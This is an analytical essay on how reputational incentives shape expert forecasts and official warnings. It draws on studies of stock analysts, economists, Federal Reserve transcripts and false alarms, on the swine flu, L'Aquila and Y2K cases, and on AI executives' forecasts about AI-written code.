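AI experts can misjudge AI progress even when their reputations are barely at stake. The Forecasting Research Institute asks panels of AI experts and superforecasters, the few people who proved exceptionally accurate in forecasting tournaments, about AI progress. It summarizes each panel's answers by their median, so individual members have little to lose by being wrong. Even so, by 2026 the institute had concluded from AI systems' recent test results that its median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

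The experts had so little at stake that fear of public embarrassment is a poor explanation for their mistake. They probably believed what they said. Years of working among colleagues who distrust bold claims about AI may have shaped those beliefs, but a survey of opinions can't show whether this happened. If the mistake was sincere, protecting experts from ridicule would make them more willing to speak but not more accurate.

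The underestimates are also weaker evidence than the number of missed questions implies. A new model tends to raise the results on many tests at once, so an expert who underestimates the results on ten tests may have made only one or two independent mistakes. An expert can also misjudge how quickly AI improves and still be right about how dangerous it is. But mistakes about speed matter for preparation, because a government that timed its precautions by the median expert's dates would have started too late if the precautions had to be ready before AI reached a given level of ability.

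AI systems may eventually supply some of these forecasts. Karger leads ForecastBench, which compares AI systems with superforecasters, and Harvard Kennedy School quotes Tetlock as saying that AI may soon be very close to the best humans or beyond them. Officials could then get forecasts from a source with no career to protect, although the company that built the system would still have an interest in its forecasts about AI.

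## The records of professional forecasters, committees and voters

Human forecasters have careers to protect. Stock analysts are among the easiest to study, because they forecast companies' earnings under their own names and the actual figures come out within months. A commercial database, I/B/E/S, collects the forecasts and identifies each analyst's employer, so researchers can see who moves to a better firm and who stops forecasting.

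### Stock analysts who depart from the consensus

In Scharfstein and Stein's model, an adviser who is wrong alone loses more standing than one who is wrong along with others. Hong, Kubik and Solomon (2000), in *Security Analysts' Career Concerns and Herding of Earnings Forecasts*, looked for this penalty by comparing new analysts with veterans. Employers have seen years of a veteran's work, so one unusual forecast should change their opinion of a veteran less than their opinion of a newcomer. They found that newcomers were more likely than veterans to lose their jobs for inaccurate forecasts and, at the same level of accuracy, for bold forecasts, meaning forecasts far from the consensus. Newcomers also made less bold forecasts, as we would expect if they knew about the penalty.

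If employers objected only to mistakes, bold and cautious newcomers with equally good records should have kept their jobs equally often. But past accuracy is only a rough measure of ability, and the database records that an analyst stopped forecasting, but not why. Some may have left for better-paid work.

The penalty may also have shrunk. In a master's thesis, *How Does Past Forecast Behavior Affect Analysts' Employment Outcome?*, Marcelino (2015) repeated the analysis with American data from 1983 to 2013. Bold analysts, especially young ones, were again more likely to disappear from the database, but the effect was smaller than in the original study. It was smaller still after 2003, by which time regulators had tightened the rules on Wall Street research.

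Newcomers may also be cautious because they know less. Clement and Tse (2005), in *Financial Analyst Characteristics and Herding Behavior in Forecasting*, found that analysts were more likely to make bold forecasts if they were experienced or had been accurate before. For an analyst with little information of her own, statistical herding makes sense whether or not she fears for her job. This would explain why newcomers stay near the consensus, but not why firms part with those who don't, unless firms take a newcomer's boldness as a sign of poor judgement, which is roughly what the reputational models assume.

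Employers also reward analysts for saying what helps the business. *Analyzing the Analysts* (Hong and Kubik, 2003) followed about 12,000 analysts at 600 brokerage houses between 1983 and 2000. Extremely accurate analysts were about 52% more likely than others to move to a more prestigious house, and extremely inaccurate ones were about 62% more likely to move to a less prestigious one. At the same level of accuracy, analysts whose forecasts were mostly above the consensus were 90% more likely to move up and 38% less likely to move down. Such moves are rare (Marcelino counted about 33 upgrades a year), so the 90% increase applies to a small probability.

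Brokerage houses earn money by selling shares, and optimistic forecasts help to sell them. When an analyst covered a company whose shares her employer was bringing to market, her career depended less on accuracy and more on optimism. Accuracy also counted for less during the stock boom of the late 1990s. Hong and Kubik give the example of Merrill Lynch, where Jonathan Cohen used valuation models and could not go along with the numbers that technology companies gave him. He left, and the firm replaced him with Henry Blodget, who was happy to follow the companies' projections. Even after the stocks Blodget had championed collapsed, the firm assigned him to Microsoft, a company many analysts wanted to cover.

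These results help separate two of the motives that are hard to tell apart in a single statement. An analyst who gave an optimistic forecast in 1999 may have been afraid of standing alone, but that fear can't explain why employers rewarded optimism more when they had shares to sell. The comparison shows what employers rewarded but not what analysts believed, since a firm that wants optimists can hire people who are sincerely optimistic.

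Competition can also push analysts away from the consensus. Each year, the magazine *Institutional Investor* publishes a list of the best analysts in each industry, and a place on it is valuable. Yin and Zhang, in *Tournaments of Financial Analysts*, found that between 1991 and 2007, analysts who were behind partway through the year were more likely than the leaders to make bolder forecasts in the remaining months. The tendency was stronger among inexperienced analysts and late in the year. A newcomer thus has reason to stay close to her colleagues' forecasts while she is doing reasonably well, and to take more risk if she falls behind.

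Once an analyst has taken an unusual position, she tends to keep it. *Do Sell-Side Stock Analysts Exhibit Escalation of Commitment?* finds that after a company announced its quarterly earnings, analysts whose forecast had been wrong and far from the consensus revised their full-year forecast less than analysts who had been close to the consensus. Prendergast and Stole's model predicts this kind of rigidity. Some of these analysts may have had good private reasons for their view.

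### Economists who grow more extreme with age

Economists who forecast unemployment and growth may exaggerate more as they become established. In *Macroeconomics Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters* (working paper 1995, published 2002), Lamont studied two decades of year-end forecasts that dozens of economists gave to *Business Week*. He found that as forecasters became older and more established, their forecasts became more radical and less accurate.

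Lamont, who had worked for a forecasting firm for two years, told The University of Chicago Magazine that forecasters are paid for their reputation, that is, for improving the firm's image or bringing in clients. Striking forecasts attract attention when they come true and are soon forgotten when they fail. But older economists may also have become overconfident or out of touch, and a magazine may keep inviting the ones who were always outspoken.

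*Macroeconomic Forecasts and Microeconomic Forecasters in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* (1997) tested Lamont's result on a survey run by the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia and found the opposite. It attributes the disagreement to a difference in how the two surveys work. It may matter that *Business Week* printed the forecasters' names, while the Philadelphia bank does not reveal who gave which forecast. Economists who exaggerate to get noticed would have no reason to do so anonymously.

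But anonymity cannot be the whole explanation. Economists on the *Wall Street Journal*'s panel also forecast under their own names, and they did not become more extreme with age, although they showed other signs of forecasting strategically. Houck, in *Evaluating the Rationality of the Forecasts of The Wall Street Journal's Panel*, contrasts that panel with the anonymous Livingston survey and considers the effect of anonymity hard to test. Different economists answer each survey, and nobody assigns them at random. Caviola and colleagues did assign people at random, and in their experiment signing a warning made people more reluctant to give it. If signing makes established economists bolder, that may be because a wrong growth forecast does them very little harm.

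In the studies of both analysts and economists, boldness increases with experience. Concern for reputation apparently makes young analysts timid and old economists extreme. Ottaviani and Sørensen's 2006 model offers one explanation. In the model, experts who know nothing about their own ability conform, while those who know it well may exaggerate to look confident. People presumably learn how good they are as they work. Incentives also differ, because a brokerage house can compare a young analyst with others who cover the same company and replace her, while an established economist who wants clients has to stand out from dozens of competitors every December.

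The findings on accuracy are harder to reconcile. Lamont's economists became less accurate as they became bolder, which should not happen if experience merely freed them to say what they thought. By contrast, Clement and Tse's bold analysts tended to have good records. An unusual forecast from an experienced person may therefore reflect better information or a wish for publicity, and the best available guide to which it is is that person's record on similar questions.

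### The Federal Reserve publishes its transcripts

The Federal Open Market Committee, which sets American interest rates, learned in 1993 that outsiders would be able to read its discussions. Staff had taped the meetings since the 1970s to help them write the minutes, and members believed that staff then erased the tapes. That October, while Congressman Henry Gonzalez was pressing the Federal Reserve to be more open, most members discovered that staff had kept typed transcripts all along. The Federal Reserve soon agreed to publish the old transcripts five years after each meeting, and later extended the rule to new ones.

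Researchers can therefore compare what the same people said when they thought their words would stay private with what they said when they knew anyone could read them. The committee's chairman, Alan Greenspan, had told Congress that publication might reduce the record to "a sterile set of bland pronouncements".

Meade and Stasavage (2008) were the first to use this change as a natural experiment. They found that members became less likely to voice disagreement with the chairman, according to *Transparency and Deliberation Within the FOMC* (Hansen, McMahon and Prat, 2018). They compared averages before and after 1993, so other changes could have produced the result. Members may have had less to disagree about because of the state of the economy, and President Clinton was appointing governors with more academic backgrounds.

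Hansen and colleagues looked at a wider range of behaviour. They studied meetings from four years before the change to four years after it and followed the 19 people who were members when it happened. They analysed two parts of each meeting separately. In the economic discussion, members present views they have prepared over several weeks. In the policy discussion, the chairman proposes what to do about interest rates and the others respond, with less chance to prepare.

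| Average change per member after 1993 | Economic discussion | Policy discussion |
|---|---|---|
| Words spoken | +9.5% (weak evidence) | +30% |
| Separate statements | −10% (could be chance) | −16% |
| Questions asked | −2.5% (could be chance) | −29% |
| Numbers cited | +53% | +45% |

In the policy discussion, members spoke less often but for longer, and they asked fewer questions. This suggests they were reading prepared remarks, much as Greenspan had feared. The evidence is not conclusive, because staff began lightly editing the transcripts after 1993, and removing short interruptions would lower the count of statements. An influential paper on interest-rate rules also appeared in 1993 and may have made central bankers everywhere more technical.

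To isolate the effect of reputation, Hansen and colleagues compared newcomers with veterans, as Hong and colleagues had done with analysts. All members faced the same economy and editors, but those with fewer years in the Federal Reserve System had more need to establish a reputation. The figures below compare a newcomer's change after 1993 with that of a colleague who had twenty more years of experience.

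Newcomers seem to have prepared more. In the economic discussion, they cited about four more numbers per meeting, an increase of roughly half the earlier average, and raised topics that their colleagues had not. In the policy discussion, they made about 1.6 fewer statements per meeting, against an earlier average of 6.3, and kept to a narrower set of topics. The estimated probability that they would voice no dissent rose by about three percentage points. Similarly, a young engineer whose meetings with the dam official became public might bring better figures but avoid contradicting the chief engineer.

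The evidence for both effects is weaker than these figures suggest. Hansen and colleagues estimated dissent from the topics that members talked about. When they instead used the measure from Meade and Stasavage's study, newcomers again seemed to dissent less, but the difference could have been due to chance. Across all members, Hansen and colleagues' own measure showed no significant change in dissent. They also ran a placebo test that treated October 1990 as the date of the change. In that test, newcomers' use of numbers in the economic discussion rose by a similar amount, though not significantly. The share of time spent on data rose after the real change but not after the placebo date, which supports the idea that newcomers prepared more. Even so, they may have quoted more data to look well prepared.

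Hansen and colleagues tried to weigh the benefit against the harm by measuring influence. They counted a member as influential if other members, especially influential ones, took up the topics she raised. Newcomers became more influential after 1993, especially with Greenspan. Hansen and colleagues conclude that the gain from preparation was probably at least as large as the loss from conformity. But a chairman can take up a newcomer's topic without learning anything from her, and the measure does not show whether the committee set interest rates any better.

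Disagreement may also have moved into private conversations that the transcripts don't cover. Greenspan used to visit the governors one by one in the week before a meeting to explain which way he was leaning. Hansen and colleagues found stronger effects when they looked only at the presidents of the regional banks, who work in other cities and had fewer chances for such conversations. This makes it less likely that private conversations explain the results, though the transcripts would still miss any objection a governor raised in private.

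The five-year delay makes the case unusually relevant to the fear of being proved wrong, because anyone who reads a transcript can already know whether the recession or inflation a member worried about happened. Members may also have feared other things, such as hostile questions from Congress.

### Voters who reward relief but not preparation

Central bankers write partly for other economists, but elected officials answer to voters, few of whom read committee transcripts. Healy and Malhotra (2009), in *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy*, compared American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. Voters rewarded the president's party for spending on relief after a disaster, but not for spending on preparedness before one. Yet Healy and Malhotra estimated that $1 spent on preparedness prevents about $15 of future damage.

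A president who cared only about votes would therefore underfund preparedness and spend generously on repairs. The prevention paradox strengthens this incentive, because families whose homes did not flood have no particular reason to thank anyone.

However, voters may not know about preparedness spending. A relief payment arrives in a household's bank account, while a strengthened levee may be twenty miles away and look much like the old one. If ignorance is the cause, officials could earn some credit by telling people what they had built and what it was for, but this won't help if voters already know and don't care. The $15 is also an average over past spending, so some new levees or emergency drills may save less. And the study covers only spending, so it can't show whether voters would also fail to reward an official who only gave a warning.

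### Whether people stop listening after false alarms

The town of Carnation in Washington State faces a real version of the dam official's problem. If the Tolt Dam upstream failed, a 30-foot wave could reach the town's roughly 2,000 residents. Nautilus' *Crying Wolf in an Age of Alarms* describes a false alarm there one morning in July 2020, when a crew working on the warning system accidentally set off a siren and a recorded message that the dam had failed. People crowded the roads out of town, and one woman who could not get through went home and waited to die.

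Seven more false alarms followed within four years. Each time the siren sounded, the mayor drove to the evacuation site on higher ground, but nobody joined him. The woman who had gone home told the magazine that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real. But the director of the town's centre for older people said the false alarms had left her staff better prepared.

Larger studies also disagree about whether false alarms make people ignore later warnings. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes in areas with different shares of false warnings. They estimated that a one-standard-deviation increase in that share raised expected deaths by 12% to 29% and expected injuries by 14% to 32%, with other measured conditions held equal. But areas with many false warnings may differ in ways they could not measure.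 For example, tornadoes may be harder to forecast in some places, which could give people there both more false warnings and less time to shelter from real ones.

A 2015 review quoted in Nautilus found that much of the research on hurricanes, tornadoes and floods showed no cry-wolf effect on households. In 2019, Lim, Liu and Egnoto reported on surveys of more than 4,000 people in the southeastern United States, where tornado warnings are common. Residents were very bad at estimating how many warnings were false, and people in areas with many false alarms reported some of the highest rates of taking shelter.

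This makes it harder to explain Simmons and Sutter's result by a loss of trust, since people can hardly lose trust over a false-alarm rate they don't know. They might still respond more slowly out of habit. The surveys also depend on what people say they do, and someone who says she always takes shelter may in fact wait ten minutes first. Death records don't have that weakness, but they contain much less information about why people died.

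Ignoring tornado warnings would be a mistake in any case. About three-quarters are false, which still leaves roughly a 25% chance of a tornado. By the earlier rule, taking shelter is worthwhile if the harm it would prevent in a tornado is more than four times the harm of an interrupted evening, and it easily is. Leaving town is much more disruptive than going down to the cellar, so people who keep responding to tornado warnings may not keep evacuating when a dam alarm sounds. The reason for the false alarm probably matters too. Carnation's siren went off because of faults in the system, which give residents more reason to distrust it than they would have to distrust a forecaster who gave a 25% chance of a tornado that didn't come.

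In a 2023 online experiment, Hembach-Stunden and colleagues compared the effects of false alarms and misses directly. They gave participants a series of ten forecasts of normal or extreme seasons, and points to spend on protection. People who often received false alarms spent less on protection than people with more accurate forecasts. Those whose forecasts often missed extreme seasons spent more, whether or not the forecast contained a warning, apparently because they no longer trusted forecasts of a normal season.

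The players risked only points in an online game, not their homes, but the result complicates a common argument for withholding doubtful warnings. An official who does this so that people will believe her next warning protects the credibility of her warnings but not of her reassurances. If she tells a town that its dam is safe and it fails, residents may not believe her next reassurance, even if it is correct.

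## Three official judgements on other hazards and what happened to those who made them

Researchers who compare hundreds of forecasters or elections can rarely find out why any one official spoke as she did, but investigators of a single episode sometimes can, because they may have her memos and can question her colleagues. Three well-documented episodes are the American swine flu programme of 1976, the L'Aquila earthquake of 2009 and the year 2000 computer problem.

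### The swine flu programme of 1976

In January 1976, recruits at Fort Dix, an army base in New Jersey, fell ill with flu, and one died. The federal Center for Disease Control (CDC) found that some had swine flu, a virus resembling the one experts blamed for the 1918 pandemic, which killed about 500,000 Americans. People under 50 probably had no immunity to it. By March, doctors knew of 13 sick men, and blood tests suggested that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. Doctors had found no spread between people anywhere else in the world.

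*The Swine Flu Affair* (Neustadt and Fineberg, 1978) reconstructs what officials did next, using government files and interviews. The health secretary who inherited the programme had asked for the study. When CDC's advisory committee met on 10 March, most members seem to have privately put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%, but they didn't mention these figures at the meeting. Their doubts were lost as the recommendation passed from one official to the next.

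| Date in 1976 | Who | Likelihood of a pandemic |
|---|---|---|
| 10 March | Most of the advisers, privately | 2% to 20% |
| 13 March | David Sencer, director of CDC, in a memo | "a strong possibility" |
| 15 March | David Mathews, health secretary, to the budget director | The virus "will kill one million Americans in 1976" |
| 24 March | President Ford, in public | "a very real possibility", unless the government acted |
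| 19 July | Theodore Cooper, assistant health secretary, to Ford | "possible", with the probability "unknown" |

Mathews had also merged two questions, whether the virus would spread and whether it would be as deadly as in 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg point out that some advisers may have applied their figure to each question separately. In that case, a figure of 2% would imply a one in 2,500 chance that the virus would both spread and be that deadly.

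Several of those involved described a fear of blame. One person at CDC called it a "no-win situation", because people would be furious if a pandemic came and they couldn't get shots, and would accuse CDC of crying wolf if it didn't come. The fear of being unprepared for a pandemic proved stronger than the fear of raising a false alarm. A senior colleague asked Sencer to imagine people dying and the public then learning that officials had made a vaccine and left it in the refrigerator. Mathews thought even a 2% or 5% risk left him no choice, because "You can't face the electorate later" and explain that the odds had seemed too low. One of Ford's advisers called Sencer's memo "a gun to our head", expecting it to leak if they rejected it.

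These officials reasoned like the dam official who expects far more blame for a miss than for a false alarm, but they also had other motives. Mathews said he would have liked a flu programme even if the risk had seemed remote. Edwin Kilbourne, a leading flu specialist who thought a pandemic very likely, wanted the country to see the value of preventive medicine. Cooper did too, and his father had told him terrible stories about 1918. Neustadt and Fineberg attribute the decision to seven or eight personal agendas that happened to converge. They are convinced that party politics was not one of them, although reporters at CBS suspected it was.

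Fear of being proved wrong doesn't fully explain why nobody stated a probability. According to Neustadt and Fineberg, the doctors thought it unprofessional to put a number on a judgement they could not call scientific, and they expected the public to misunderstand it. Sencer and Cooper were proud of refusing to give one. Calling the probability "unknown" still protected them from being proved wrong.

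Without a probability from Cooper, Ford also had no estimate to revise. By July, there had been no new cases for months, and most specialists thought a pandemic was becoming less likely. When Ford asked whether anything had changed, Cooper replied, accurately, that a pandemic was still possible and its probability still unknown, so Ford pressed on. If Cooper had told him 10% in March and 2% in July, Ford would have had a reason to reconsider.

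Vaccination began on 1 October, and more than 40 million people received the vaccine within eleven weeks. The pandemic never came, but doctors noticed cases of Guillain-Barré syndrome, an occasionally fatal paralysis, among those vaccinated. Neustadt and Fineberg report that vaccination seemed to make the syndrome eleven times as likely, while *Responding to Vaccine Safety Signals during Pandemic Influenza* puts the early estimate at about seven times. The risk was still small. About one vaccinated person in 105,000 developed the syndrome and one in two million died, or roughly 380 cases and 20 deaths among 40 million people. Because there was no swine flu to justify even a small risk, officials suspended the programme on 16 December.

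A *New York Times* article called the swine flu programme a "fiasco", and the name stuck. In February 1977, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, replaced Sencer. The news broke during a public meeting about the vaccine, and reporters assumed that Califano was punishing him for the programme. Califano said he wanted to choose his own director after Sencer's ten years in the post. His department did think that swine flu had made Sencer less effective, but also that he had been in the job too long.

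Whether this judgement was fair depends on which decision we look at. If the government had vaccinated 200 million people, as it first intended, the vaccine would have killed about 100 of them at the death rate estimated later. If the chance of a pandemic was 2%, then, leaving money aside, the programme was still better than doing nothing as long as it would have saved more than 5,000 lives in a pandemic. Critics who condemned it only because no pandemic came were judging by the outcome.

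The government could also have made the vaccine and stored it unless there was a new outbreak. At the meeting on 10 March, one of the advisers, Russell Alexander, asked at what point they would stop preparing to immunize everyone and store the vaccine instead, but nobody answered him. CDC's staff had already rejected storage because a shot takes two weeks to work, by which time air travellers could have carried the virus across the country. Officials in sceptical states later claimed they could have vaccinated people within two months of a new outbreak, which would have been too slow if CDC's staff were right. Waiting would also have saved little money, since the vaccine accounted for $100 million of the programme's estimated cost of $134 million.

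Neustadt and Fineberg conclude that it was reasonable to start making the vaccine but a mistake to inject people without clearer evidence of danger. They would have preferred an announced trigger for vaccination, such as a second outbreak of a given size. They admit they wrote with hindsight, but Alexander raised the same point before the outcome was known. The advisers' private estimates are harder to trust because they gave them in interviews after the pandemic had failed to appear, and some may have remembered being more doubtful than they had been.

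Thirty years later, Sencer defended the decision in *Reflections on the 1976 Swine Flu Vaccination Program* (Sencer and Millar, 2006). He and Millar argue that it is better to overreact than to underreact when lives are at stake, though they accept that the decision deserves serious debate. They also write that CDC had deliberately played down the 1918 pandemic, but the facts at the start of Sencer's memo included the 450,000 American deaths he attributed to it. Mathews went much further than the memo, but Sencer had supplied the comparison with 1918.

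Richard Krause headed the federal institute for infectious diseases and supported mass vaccination against swine flu in 1976. In *The Swine Flu Episode and the Fog of Epidemics*, Krause (2006) recalls that people thought he had acted too fast on swine flu and too slowly when AIDS appeared in 1981. This resembles the swing between errors that Tetlock and Mellers described in intelligence agencies, but Krause doesn't say that the first criticism caused the second delay. He also reports a later calculation that each person with the 1976 virus would have infected only 1.1 to 1.2 others, which suggests that it would not have caused a major epidemic. Nobody had that figure in 1976, so it is no reason to fault the people who decided then.

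### The L'Aquila earthquake of 2009

In early 2009, a series of small tremors shook L'Aquila, a town in central Italy. On 31 March, the Major Risks Commission, a group of experts who advised the government, met to discuss them. Bernardo De Bernardinis, the deputy head of Italy's Civil Protection Department, told the public there was no reason to worry. On 6 April, an earthquake of magnitude 6.3 killed more than 300 people.

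The reassurance drew on the idea that small tremors release energy and so make a large earthquake less likely. But small tremors release too little energy to make much difference. An earthquake's energy rises about 32-fold with each whole step in magnitude, so it would take roughly 90,000 tremors of magnitude 3 to release as much energy as the earthquake that followed.

In October 2012, a court in L'Aquila convicted De Bernardinis and six scientists and engineers of manslaughter and sentenced each to six years in prison. The verdict caused international outrage. According to ZME Science (2015), the trial judge, Marco Billi, faulted the seven for failing in their legal duties by giving a "superficial, approximate and generic" analysis of the risk. Physics World reports that he also blamed them, in 943 pages of reasons, for joining uncritically in a "media operation" ordered by Guido Bertolaso,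 the head of the department. Billi expressly denied that their offence was failing to predict an earthquake, though Mackinnon (2014), in *Italy quake experts win appeal in 'science on trial' case*, says they faced jail for that.

Three appeal judges overturned most of this in November 2014. They found that the six experts had committed no crime, and they cut De Bernardinis's sentence to two years. *Seismologists Cleared of Manslaughter for Downplaying Quake Risk* (Scientific American, 2014) reports that the judges acquitted De Bernardinis over 16 deaths but not 13 others. A year later, Italy's highest court confirmed the acquittals and upheld his conviction, according to *Italy's supreme court clears L'Aquila earthquake scientists for good* (Cartlidge, 2015).

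One issue in the appeal was whether experts must correct a mistake that someone else is about to pass on to the public. *Appeals court overturns manslaughter convictions of six* reports that the defence argued that informing the public was the job of De Bernardinis and two local officials at the meeting. The prosecutor, Romolo Como, replied that the experts were an official commission. One of them, Franco Barberi, had asked the others what they thought of the energy idea, and none had answered. "Why didn't anyone object to this?" Como asked.

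They may have stayed silent because they thought the idea too weak to discuss, or because they didn't want to contradict the department that had called them together. The evidence about Bertolaso is more direct. According to Rosen (2014), a wiretap released during the trial implicated him in suggesting the energy idea and in calling the meeting as a "media move" to calm the public. If so, he had chosen the message before the experts reviewed the evidence. But the recording doesn't establish why he wanted calm. He may have feared blame for a panic over nothing, or believed that the tremors made the town safer.

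On the evidence then available, it was fair to criticize the reassurance but not to expect anyone to have predicted the earthquake. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the tremors had raised the chance of a major earthquake within a week from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1,000. An official could truthfully have said that one was very unlikely, but not that the tremors made people safer, because the risk was a hundred times higher than usual. He would have been just as wrong to say so if no earthquake had come, although without a death nobody would have prosecuted him for manslaughter.

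Giampaolo Giuliani, a former laboratory technician, claims he did predict it, and Como spoke in support of him at the appeal. One apparent success proves little without a list of his other predictions.

The courts convicted the man who spoke to the public and cleared the experts who had kept quiet when a colleague asked for their opinion. An expert who wanted above all to stay out of court might conclude from these final rulings that she should advise in private and leave public statements to others. An official might decide to warn of every tremor, or to say nothing about any of them. The outrage in 2012 makes it plausible that some people became more cautious, but it does not establish that they did, or whether they warned more or said less as a result. To find out, researchers would have to compare what Italian agencies said about similar tremors before and after the convictions, preferably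 alongside agencies in a country that had no such trial.

### The year 2000 computer problem

Many older computer programs stored only the last two digits of a year, so they could not tell 2000 from 1900. The computer scientist Bob Bemer published warnings about this in 1971 and 1979, but most businesses and government agencies thought the date was too far away to matter, according to EBSCO's *Y2K "Crisis"*.

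Peter de Jager, a Canadian computer engineer, got more attention with his 1993 article "Doomsday 2000". In an oral history published by Columbia Engineering, he recalls an office system that failed on 1 January 1990 because it stored the year as a single digit. He then set the clock on his own computer to just before midnight on 31 December 1999, switched the machine off and waited ten minutes. When he switched it on again, it showed the year as 1984.

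Governments and companies eventually spent about $300 billion on preparations, according to The Conversation's *If you think the millennium bug was a hoax, here comes a history lesson*. Some officials expected chaos in countries that had done less. The US State Department issued a travel advisory for Russia, Ukraine, Belarus and Moldova and let non-essential staff go home for the new year. The official leading Paraguay's preparations reportedly predicted that its government would have to declare martial law.

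Very little happened. Scientific American described the night as a "mega non-event", and *An epic global disaster that failed to materialise*, in The Irish Times, asked whether it had been "the biggest global con of all time".

People who say the repairs worked can point to the failures that did occur. Newsday counts hundreds, including problems at more than a dozen nuclear power plants, delayed payments from Medicare (the American health insurance scheme for older people) and trouble with a military satellite intelligence system. Programmers on duty that night fixed most of them quickly. On this view, the quiet night is an example of the prevention paradox.

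Sceptics reply that countries which spent little, such as Russia and China, also had few problems. Quiggin, in *Y2K*, argues that in most cases it would have been best to wait and repair whatever broke. He points out that computers were already making calculations about the year 2000 throughout 1999, and that the research firm Gartner had suggested about 30% of failures would come before the deadline. But no serious incidents occurred that year, even among the schools, businesses and countries that had done little or nothing. Young, in *Reflection on Y2K*, notes that companies which started late usually finished in time, so the work may have been easier than people had feared.

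Defenders of the repairs dispute the comparison between countries. Newsday points out that many other countries depended less on computers than the United States and could borrow solutions Americans had already worked out. The Conversation adds that software companies sent repairs to customers around the world, which protected people who had not prepared.

The quiet night can't settle the argument, as a calculation with invented numbers illustrates. Suppose the danger was at first equally likely to be serious or slight. Suppose also that a country that made repairs had a 90% chance of a quiet night if the danger was serious, and a 98% chance if it was slight. By Bayes' rule, a quiet night lowers the probability that the danger was serious only from 50% to 48%, because a quiet night was likely either way.

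We should learn more from a country that made no repairs. If a serious danger would have left it only a 20% chance of a night without failures, such a night lowers our belief in that danger to 17%. But if the country had few computers and received repaired software from abroad, its chance might have been 70%, and our belief falls only to 42%. The dispute therefore depends on how much protection these countries received without paying for it, which we can't learn from the absence of failures.

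Schools make a better comparison than whole countries, because a school that did nothing may have used the same software as a neighbour that spent heavily. If neither had problems in January 2000, the spending probably achieved little there. This doesn't tell us much about hospitals or power stations, where waiting for a failure could kill people, so checking is sensible even though it will often find nothing. In CIO's *Was the Y2K Millennium Bug fear overblown?*, a man named Aaron estimates from memory that about 70% of the concern proved unfounded, but says that banks and hospitals had to check anyway.

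The warning that important systems would fail without repairs was fair given what people knew in the 1990s, since anyone could confirm the fault by setting a computer's clock forward. Predictions of national collapse had much weaker support, and the lack of early failures should have made forecasters less confident by late 1999.

Programmers and consultants profited from the repairs, so some people suspected them of inventing the danger. But some experts were surprised when little went wrong, which suggests they had believed the danger was real. Maggie Parent, who represented an investment bank in an international group working on the problem, said afterwards that they had expected "some significant blowouts" and were struggling to explain the calm, according to the Cult Education Institute's *Computer Experts Try to Explain Why Y2K Bug's Bite Wasn't Worse*. Some managers may have approved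 repairs because their peers did, but others may sincerely have thought the repairs necessary.

### How far these cases can be generalized

The interviews and dated memos from the swine flu programme show that fear of blame has influenced a major decision at least once.

We can't tell from these three cases how often the fear of being proved wrong shapes what officials say. People remember them because the outcomes made officials look wrong, and that would sometimes happen even if every official judged perfectly. If officials correctly gave each of 200 separate dangers a 5% chance and reassured the public each time, about ten disasters would follow. A historian who studied only those ten would find a reassuring statement before every one and might conclude that officials habitually play down risks.

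The forgotten cases are hard to study. Sencer and Millar mention that doctors recorded two people infected with swine flu viruses in the United States in 1974 and 1975. Both patients had been in close contact with pigs, and the virus spread no further than their families. The government launched no vaccination programme, and no pandemic followed. Nobody commissioned a study of why officials had stayed calm, so we don't know whether any of them worried about being blamed.

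## AI company leaders and their forecasts

Leaders of AI companies leave an unusually full record because they give long interviews, and other people keep the transcripts. Some of these transcripts contain dates and probabilities, rather than the modest, vague statements we would expect if the leaders mainly feared being proved wrong. In March 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said at the Council on Foreign Relations that AI models as intelligent as Nobel Prize winners in many fields were two, three or maybe four years away. He put his confidence at 70% or 80% and added that, if progress stopped, people might "spend the next ten years laughing at me".

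He had evidently considered that he might be ridiculed, and he made the forecast anyway. Nobody can score it yet because its window runs from March 2027 to March 2029, but he made a much shorter-term forecast in the same interview.

### Ninety percent of the code

Amodei thought AI would be "writing 90 percent of the code" in three to six months, and that in twelve months "we may be in a world" where AI wrote essentially all of it. Other executives expected slower change. Arvind Krishna, the head of IBM, said that week that 20% to 30% was more realistic. Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, projected 95% within five years, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Says AI Now Writes 90% of Its Code*.

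Amodei did not say whose code he meant. Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, checked his forecast a little over seven months later in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* It used a generous reading, that he meant only his own company's code, and estimated that AI wrote about half of the code Anthropic merged, meaning code that engineers accept into the shared codebase. A few teams had reached 90%. The Information asked Claude to grade the forecast industry-wide. Claude gave it an F and estimated that AI had generated about 40% of all code, but only 20% to 25% of the code that companies put into use. A chatbot's summary of industry surveys is weak evidence, but on those figures Krishna was closer.

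Redwood Research interprets the forecast as roughly a 65% chance that AI would reach 90% within six months. If that didn't happen, the squared scale used in forecasting tournaments would give a 65% forecast a penalty of 0.42, compared with 0.06 for a 25% forecast. One such miss doesn't show that someone forecasts badly, since even a perfectly calibrated forecaster would be wrong about a third of the time at 65%.

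Anthropic's figures have since risen. In January 2026, Boris Cherny, who leads its coding product, said that AI wrote "pretty much 100%" of the company's code (Fortune, 2026). Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives a lower official figure, more than 80% of merged code as of May 2026, though Cherny may have been counting differently. For Anthropic, Amodei's predicted date was too early by at least several months, and Krishna's figure was far too low. The five years in Scott's forecast have not yet passed.

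A high share of AI-written code also implies a smaller productivity gain than it seems to. If writing code takes 40% of an engineer's week and AI does nine-tenths of it, the same work takes 64% as long, so she gets about 1.6 times as much done. METR (2026), a group that measures AI abilities, adds that AI-written code may be wordier, and that some of it is too marginal for anyone to have written before. Amodei has described teams as roughly ten times more productive. But METR notes that in the system card for its Mythos model, a formal document on the model's abilities and risks, Anthropic describes the overall gain in research and development as "well short of" a doubling.

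The clearest sign of concern for reputation came after the six months had passed. In an interview that autumn, Amodei said the forecast was "absolutely true" within Anthropic. When the interviewer asked whether he meant all of its code, he answered that it was true on many teams but not uniformly. Redwood Research criticized this more than the original mistake, pointing out that he had an incentive to suggest both that he had been right and that AI was advancing quickly. He may also have had only a vague idea of the number. Either way, he behaved much like the stock analysts who stick to an unusual forecast after the results come in.

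Redwood Research worried that its criticism would discourage executives from making specific forecasts, and promised to praise those who made meaningful ones. The worry is reasonable, because Amodei's forecast attracted scrutiny because it had a number and a deadline. Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, gave neither when he called AI "wildly overhyped in the short term" at an event in June 2023 (Fortune, 2023), so nothing that happened later could prove him wrong.

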